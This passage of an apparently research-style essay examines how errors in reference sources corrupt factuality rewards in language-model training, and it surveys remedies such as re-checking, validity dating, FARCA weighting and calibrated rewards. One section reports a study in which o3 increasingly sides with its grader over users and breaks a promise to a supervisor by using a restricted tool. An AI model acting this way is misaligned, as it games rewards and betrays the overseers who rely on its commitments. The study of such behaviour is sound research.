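These experiments show that a model trained to imitate a faulty source doesn't have to adopt imitation as its rule. The evidence is weaker when the source is an encyclopedia than when it is a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that a large model may not readily represent a small model's mistakes, which makes them hard to imitate, and they found better generalization when the errors were harder for the student to copy. A large model has been trained on Wikipedia and many copies of it, so Wikipedia's errors may be easier to imitate. Burns and colleagues also used supervised labels for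 classification, where one concept covers every example, but a model can't use what it has learned about other chemists to detect that Varga's article is wrong.

Which of two equally good rules a model learns may depend on what is most salient to it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines, tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalize. For premise 5, the question then becomes whether the truth or the reference is more salient to a language model, and the answer may differ between a well-documented event and an obscure appointment in Pécs.

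### Models that follow their grader

Some recent evidence favours premise 5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning makes a model reward-seeking, meaning that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect for the same reason that conformity is. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically.

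The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believe. They took two copies of the same model and fine-tuned them on invented documents, a method that other researchers had used to implant false facts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other party and $f$ the style, the measure is

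$$\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader over the user. The conflict between the two matters because a model told only what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer it too, and follow it for their sake. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please one known party. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

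The team then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences between other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

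| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often when it had no documents as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour.

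The result has limits. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, here mostly programming, where models encounter many obvious graders. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on another model, the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after RLVR, but found no such effect.

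Following a grader also doesn't necessarily mean following a reference. A reward-seeking model would give Wikipedia's wrong date only if it believed that its grader checks answers against Wikipedia. If it believed that the grader knows the truth, it would give its own best estimate. A model could also conform to Wikipedia just from a habit of recalling it, without any idea of a grader, so the negative result on Olmo 3 doesn't refute premise 5.

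Reinforcement learning can also spread good habits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements that extended beyond the training subjects and persisted under adversarial pressure. This makes it plausible that rewarding true statements could produce general truthfulness. But the result can't settle whether the models learned the traits or learned what their graders take the traits to be, since both would produce good scores.

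### Why a general habit can beat a memorized answer

A model can reproduce a wrong entry by memorizing "1986" for Varga or by acquiring a habit of recalling what the encyclopedia says. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a way to compare the two. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy mathematical model, that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

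An example shows why this could apply to references. Suppose a model encounters divergent questions 1,000 times in training, either as 20 questions that each come up 50 times or as 1,000 questions that each come up once. Each memorized answer can be reinforced 50 times in the first case but only once in the second. The general habit can be reinforced 1,000 times in both cases, because it earns the reward on every such question. A larger and more varied training set should therefore produce fewer memorized errors and more pressure towards the general habit, provided that some of the model's answers already come from that habit.

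Training can also reinforce the habit of recalling the encyclopedia without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* trained a toy policy with GRPO on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. Recalling the encyclopedia probably correlates with quality on most factual questions, because encyclopedias are usually right. So the habit could spread mainly through questions where the reference is correct.

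### When copying the reference improves accuracy

This suggests that conformity can be defended because it improves a model that knows little. For example, suppose a reference is right on 96% of 1,000 questions, one model is right on 60% of them, and another is right on 98%. The example assumes that each model's errors are independent of the reference's and that neither model ever gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

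| Per 1,000 questions | 60%-accurate model | 98%-accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before copying | 600 | 980 |
| Mistakes that copying corrects | 384 | 19 |
| True answers that copying replaces with errors | 24 | 39 |
| Right after copying | 960 | 960 |
| Rewarded before copying | 576 | 941 |
| Rewarded after copying | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Copying everything from the reference raises the weaker model's accuracy by 36 percentage points and lowers the stronger model's by 2. The effect on accuracy is zero when a model is exactly as accurate as its reference.

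The reward rises in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward won't notice when the crossover has passed. Questions on which the reference is wrong account for 40 of the weaker model's 424 additional rewards and about 40 of the stronger model's 59. Better models therefore gain less reward from the reference's correct answers, but about the same amount from its errors.

Copying every reference answer isn't the most accurate policy, even for the weaker model. Suppose its 60% average combines 99% accuracy on a third of the questions with about 40% on the rest, and it can recognize which questions are in that third. If it kept its own answers there and copied the reference elsewhere, it would be right on 970 questions instead of 960. But its reward would fall from 1,000 to about 984, because it would disagree with the reference on 16 questions, even though the reference is usually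 wrong on those. So the defence doesn't justify a reward that penalizes every departure from the reference.

The calculation also assumes that the model can look up the reference's answer. Without search, a conforming model must answer a new question from its memory of the encyclopedia, which may be no more reliable than its memory of anything else.

### An experiment that would decide premise 5

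A decisive test of this argument needs questions that never appeared in factuality training, and the model must have learned both what the reference says about them and that good evidence contradicts it. Researchers can rarely be sure the model has learned either of these things when they use real encyclopedias, so they would do better to test it on invented subjects.

Suppose researchers invent 10,000 academics like Varga. Before giving any rewards, they train a model on several independent records of each career, such as staff lists, letters and obituaries, and on an invented encyclopedia that agrees with those records for 97% of the people. They can then use direct questions to confirm that the model has learned the contents of the records and, separately, of the encyclopedia.

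The researchers then train the model for factuality on half of the people, using the encyclopedia as the reference. One copy trains on all the entries for that half, including the wrong ones. Another trains only on the correct entries, so it always gets the same reward for a true answer as for one that matches the encyclopedia. Both copies may answer "I don't know".

The test uses the other half. As in the experiments on o3, the researchers fine-tune further copies on new documents, this time about the encyclopedia. In one version it says that a given academic left her post in 1986, and in the other that she left in 1984, while all the records continue to show 1988. The conformity gap is

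$$P(\text{answers 1986} \mid \text{entry says 1986}) - P(\text{answers 1986} \mid \text{entry says 1984})$$

The questions should ask when she left, without mentioning the encyclopedia or any grading. A parallel test would change the records and leave the entry alone, to check that a model with a small gap is following the evidence and not just ignoring new documents. Comparing the gap before and after the factuality training would separate four outcomes:

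| Change in the gap for people outside the training set | Conclusion about premise 5 |
|---|---|
| Rises only in the copy trained on wrong entries too | True, because of the reference's errors |
| Rises equally in both copies | True even with an accurate training set, because of inductive bias |
| Stays the same, though the first copy repeats wrong dates it was trained on | False: the model memorized answers and learned no rule |
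| Falls in both copies | False: training made the model more responsive to evidence |

Spreading the same number of rewards over 500 people and then over 5,000 would test whether more variety makes a model more likely to learn the general habit. Repeating the experiment with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of entries wrong would measure how much error the reference can contain before the model no longer learns a truthful rule.

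## Repairing, dating and weighting the reference

A developer would want fewer wrong entries in the reference. Adjusting the training update for a known error rate did not help in Zhu and Kang's experiments, because the adjustment doesn't show which entries are wrong. Someone has to find those entries, or the reward has to depend less on them.

### Re-checking entries before training

Correcting the same researchers' database questions by hand produced more accurate models, which is the best evidence that repair helps. The main drawback is the labour. At the rates that the contradiction-finding program CLAIRE showed on Wikipedia, it would flag about 6,300 claims in a reference of 100,000, and about 3,300 of those would be confirmed as contradictions. Reviewers would still have to work out which side of each contradiction was false.

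Developers can save much of this work by sampling the model's answers first and re-checking only the questions on which those answers earn different rewards. In the earlier example of an answer key with 1,000 questions and 30 wrong answers, that means 185 questions. Re-checking them would find every wrong answer in the key that was affecting training at that point, with less than a fifth of the effort. Developers would need to repeat this as the model changed, because a question that the model always fails now may affect training later.

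Models that search the web can do part of the checking, as they did for SimpleQA Verified, but they may share the reference's errors. Suppose that 18 of the 30 wrong keys are typing mistakes and 12 are popular errors like the Alan MacMasters hoax. A searching model would probably catch the typing mistakes and confirm the popular errors. The share of wrong keys would fall from 3% to 1.2%, but the damage to training might hardly fall, because the policy seldom produced the typing mistakes and may have learned the popular errors from the same pages as the searching model. The searching model therefore needs different evidence, such as the University of Pécs's staff records for Ilse Varga.

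Re-checking works best for wrong entries. It also corrects a stale entry, but only until the fact changes again. A contested claim has no single correct answer, so the best repair is to replace the reference answer with several answers, each attributed to its source.

### Giving facts a period of validity

A reference can avoid going stale if it records when each fact was true. Its entry for the governor of Pennsylvania would have two rows:

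| Governor | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Wolf | January 2015 | January 2023 |
| Josh Shapiro | January 2023 | – |

Each training question then carries a date $t$, and an answer $y$ earns the reward if it matches the value $v_i$ whose period, from $s_i$ to $e_i$, includes that date:

$$r(y,t) = \mathbb{1}[\,y = v_i \text{ for the row with } s_i \le t < e_i\,]$$

"Wolf" earns the reward if the question is dated December 2021, and "Shapiro" earns it if the question is dated 2024.

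A developer who has only an old snapshot can get part of the benefit by adding the snapshot's date to every question. The answer to "Who was governor on 20 December 2021?" does not change over time. With dated questions, a model that habitually answers as of December 2021 is also rewarded for doing so only when the question is about that month.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this kind of bookkeeping in the memory of AI agents, not in training. The system, MemStrata, comes from Yadav's company. It stores each statement as a row with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8080". When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different object, MemStrata ends the old row's period of validity and adds a new row.

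Comparing the wording of statements can't distinguish contradictions from restatements of the same fact. On a standard measure of text similarity, contradictory statements scored 0.81 on average and restatements scored 0.80, because changing a detail such as a port number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

Yadav compared MemStrata with ordinary retrieval on four sets of facts that changed, such as software versions and settings. A 7-billion-parameter model that had to answer gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0% to 3% with MemStrata. On facts that didn't change, the two methods did about equally well. The statements followed simple templates, so extracting facts from an encyclopedia's prose would be harder. MemStrata keeps the closed rows to answer questions about earlier dates, but Yadav did not test this.

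Always preferring the newest statement would also be risky for an encyclopedia. A system that did so would have accepted the 2012 edit that credited MacMasters with inventing the toaster. If two historians disagreed about Varga's compound, the system would mark whichever view it had recorded first as outdated. Periods of validity should therefore come from dated evidence about the world, not from the order in which the system received statements. Wikidata's dated lists of office-holders, which Elbadry and colleagues used, are a good source for some subjects.

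For other subjects, someone has to find the dates, and each date is another claim that may be wrong. Some claims shouldn't have a period of validity. For example, later trials can refute the claim that a drug works, but they can't make it outdated.

### Giving more weight to verdicts that depend on the evidence

Even an accurate, current reference produces bad rewards if the checker ignores it. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by checking each claim twice, once with all the evidence and once without the sentence most similar to the claim. If the verdict barely changes, the checker was probably relying on general plausibility, so *FARCA* gives the verdict less weight.

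The checker's score $h$ runs from 0 to 1, and FARCA converts it to $r = 2h - 1$, so that support is positive, contradiction is negative and a neutral verdict is 0. If $\tilde r$ is the score without the key sentence, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - \mu)/\tau}}, \qquad \Delta = |r - \tilde r|$$

Xie and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.16, the median change in a sample of training data, and $\tau$ to 0.2. The factual part of the reward is the average of $w\,r$ over all claims in the model's reasoning. In a pilot study with three checkers, verdicts that depended more on the key sentence were more accurate.

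FARCA also applies each verdict to the words that state the claim. If the whole answer has the GRPO advantage $A$, those words get

$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

The researchers trained two models of 3 billion parameters. Averaged over four tests of factual accuracy, FARCA beat the best earlier method by 1.75 points on the Qwen model and 2.21 on the Llama model. Setting every weight to 1 lowered the Qwen model's average from 25.4 to 24.4, so the weighting contributed about a point. The drawback is that FARCA must check every claim a second time and use GPT-4o to split the reasoning into claims and locate the words each claim came from.

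The weight measures how much a verdict depends on the evidence, which is no help when the evidence is false. The scores below are invented, but the weights come from the formula:

| Claim about Varga | Score with the article | Score without the key sentence | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She left Pécs in 1986 (false, but in the article) | +0.90 | 0 | 0.98 | +0.88 |
| She left Pécs in 1988 (true) | −0.90 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.88 |
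| She was born in Szeged (true, stated twice in the article) | +0.90 | +0.90 | 0.31 | +0.28 |
| She published in journals (plausible, not in the article) | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0.31 | +0.19 |

In the last row, FARCA works as intended by discounting a verdict that the checker based on plausibility. But the false date earns almost full credit because the article states it so clearly. In an otherwise good answer with an advantage of +1, the words giving the true date would get an advantage of −0.85. FARCA would therefore penalize the true date more precisely than a reward for the whole answer does.

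The row about Szeged suggests another weakness. A fact that the evidence states twice gets less weight than one it states once, because removing either sentence alone doesn't change the verdict. Xie and colleagues tested neither case. To catch the false date, a system would need evidence from outside the passage, like the evidence annotators used when they trained reward models to judge correctness after faithfulness.

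### Estimating which sources are reliable

Other sources can provide outside evidence. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several clinicians from their pattern of agreement, without knowing the right answers. A source that usually agrees with reliable sources is probably reliable, and a claim that reliable sources make is probably true. Each estimate depends on the other, so the method alternates between them until they stop changing.

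Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied this idea to the web at Google. The basic version starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time. It works out the probability of each possible answer, resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, and repeats. If a source has accuracy $A$ and there are $n$ possible wrong answers, its support multiplies the odds of an answer by

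$$\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

The full version separates a page's own errors from the far more common mistakes made by the programs that extracted its facts. Without this step, extraction mistakes could make a good source look unreliable. The team used 2.8 billion extracted facts to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages. This kind of score depends on what a page states. A page's popularity is a weak sign of accuracy, since gossip sites can be very popular.

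The formula assumes that sources make their errors independently. Suppose that three websites give 1986 as the year Varga left Pécs, while a staff list and an obituary give 1988. With $A = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, each source multiplies the odds for its year by 40. Since 1986 has one more source, the formula favours it by 40 to 1. But if all three websites copied the encyclopedia, 1986 has only one independent source and 1988 has two, so the odds should be 40 to 1 in favour of 1988.

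Repeating the calculation makes the mistake worse. The websites now look more accurate because they agree with the favoured answer, and the staff list looks less accurate. In the next round, the websites' votes count for more on every question they cover.

Researchers have tried to detect copying by looking at the values that sources share. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports that this can significantly improve the results, but *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports that it made the process 10 to 100 times slower, even with only 55 sources and 16,000 items. Dong and colleagues describe detecting copying among billions of web sources as an open problem. The underlying data can also be poor. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found many low-quality sources in two subjects that its researchers had expected to be fairly clean.

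The MacMasters hoax would be hard to detect this way, because the newspapers and books that repeated it may have had little else in common. The dates of the sources would be a better clue, since nobody mentioned MacMasters before 2012, although he had supposedly made his invention in 1893.

Reliability estimates can also mislead when a reference is outdated or contested rather than simply wrong. Old pages naming Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania may outnumber new ones naming Josh Shapiro. On a contested question, the method assumes that there is one true answer and can assign near-certainty to one side of a three-to-two split among historians.

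### Rewarding abstention and calibrated confidence

If the reference can't be made reliable enough, a reward can at least allow the model to express doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

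They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being marked correct, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $t$, so a model should answer only if it is more confident than the target. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a target of two-thirds.)

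*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which amounts to a 50% target. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a test of factual questions with retrieved documents. The last row is calculated from the reported scores.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
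| Abstaining scored as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining scored as 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining scored as 0, with a simple rule-based checker | 0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

With a good checker, giving abstentions a neutral score halved the wrong answers and only slightly reduced the correct ones. But with the rule-based checker, which is worse at recognizing partly correct answers, the model stopped answering almost entirely. A wrong reference entry creates the same incentive to abstain on its own question, because the true answer loses a point and abstaining doesn't.

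A reward can also ask for a degree of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 when the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term, the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by reporting the true probability of a match. If that probability is $p$, reporting $q = p$ gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also has no incentive to choose an answer that is sure to be wrong and report zero confidence.

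On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with this reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other datasets the gap was still 0.21, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

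Here, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers agree with the key. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong and the model can't tell which, it should report 97% confidence in facts it knows perfectly, which is reasonable. But if it has learned that the key gives 1986 for Varga, it gets the highest reward by answering 1986 with full confidence, even if that date is wrong.

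Contested questions show the difference between matching references and finding the truth. Suppose that ten references discuss who first synthesized Varga's compound. Seven name her colleague and three name Varga. Each time the question comes up in training, the program picks one of the ten at random as the key. If the model names the colleague with confidence $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7 - \big[0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2\big] = 0.49 - (q - 0.7)^2$$

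The best report is therefore 70%, the share of references that name the colleague. Grading against several references is better than grading against a single fixed key, because with a single key the best report would be 100% for whichever chemist it named, and the model would learn nothing about the dispute.

But the 70% is the share of references that name the colleague, not the probability that the colleague was first. If five of the seven references copied one of the other two, only two independent sources name the colleague and three name Varga. Counting only independent sources would lower the best report to 40%, although nothing about the history had changed. If someone found a laboratory notebook that made Varga's priority almost certain, the reward would still favour 70% until the references changed. And if historians disagree only about what counts as a synthesis, there may be no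 fact for the probability to describe. The model should therefore say that seven of ten references name the colleague.

### Rewards without an outside reference

Training can also reward a model for what it already knows. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each prompt eight times before training and split the answers into claims. They checked the claims and compiled those that passed into a list of facts for each prompt. They then used both the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to score truthfulness. During reinforcement learning, which used no searches, the policy earned rewards for covering the list, not contradicting it and getting a high truthfulness score.

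With Qwen2.5-14B, FActScore on biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, compared with 54.8% when FActScore itself was the reward. The model also covered more relevant facts on LongFact, a test of long answers. Training on the truthfulness part of the reward alone raised FActScore to 69.6%, but the model left out much more. Calculating the reward took about 2 seconds per answer instead of 10.6, after 20 hours of preparation.

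The method still has an outside reference, because the check before training used a Wikipedia dump from July 2025. Suppose the original model gives 1988 for Varga in six of eight answers and 1986 in the other two. The check puts 1986 on the list and labels 1988 as refuted. Wrong entries that the model never repeats stay off the list, but they do little harm in ordinary training either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward tied to the model's own knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and they rely on Wikipedia to correct them. By design, the method can't teach the model new facts.

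Intuitor, one of the methods they compared, uses no outside reference and rewards a model for its own confidence. It raised FActScore from 48.7% to 52.7%, starting from a different version of the 14-billion-parameter model. A reward like this would protect 1988 from an error in the encyclopedia if the model was already sure of that year, but it would also reinforce 1986 if the model was sure of that instead.

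A separate judge can replace the answer key instead. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) rewarded each answer with the probability that it was correct, as estimated by a judge of about 26 billion parameters. They adjusted these estimates with two numbers fitted on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, then trained Qwen3-1.7B on other problems without showing the judge the reference answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% with random rewards.

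This is a promising way to use an imperfect key, because two numbers can't store a wrong answer to a particular question. Scattered mistakes among the 1,024 labels would only make the judge slightly too cautious or too confident. But the calibration didn't hold everywhere. On problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. In a test on graduate-level science questions, answers that it scored above 0.9 before the adjustment were right only 76% of the time.

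A calibrated judge can also be wrong about the same fact every time. If it gives 90% to each of a thousand answers and 900 are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, but training still rewards the other 100. A judge can check a mathematical solution by following the steps, but for the year Varga left Pécs it has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may have learned 1986 from the encyclopedia.

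### Which remedy suits which defect

| Remedy | Wrong entries | Stale entries | Contested claims | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checking entries | Helps, unless the repairer shares the error | Helps until the next change | Helps only if the repair lists competing views | Human labour |
| Periods of validity | Little help | Helps most | Little help | Finding reliable dates |
| Weighting by evidence (FARCA) | Corrects the checker's guesses, not the entry | No help | No help | A second check of each claim |
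| Estimating source reliability | Helps if errors are independent | Fails if old pages dominate | Picks a winner | Copies count as confirmation |
| Rewarding abstention | Fewer guesses, but also fewer true answers | Same | Avoids taking sides, but doesn't report the dispute | Too much silence |
| Rewarding calibrated confidence | Lowers confidence slightly | Same | Helps if several references grade the answer | Mistaking agreement for truth |
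| Using the model's own knowledge | Helps only where the model knows better | Helps only if the model is newer | Little help | Entrenching its mistakes |
| Using a calibrated judge | Helps only where the judge knows better | Helps only if the judge is newer | Little help | Entrenching the judge's mistakes |
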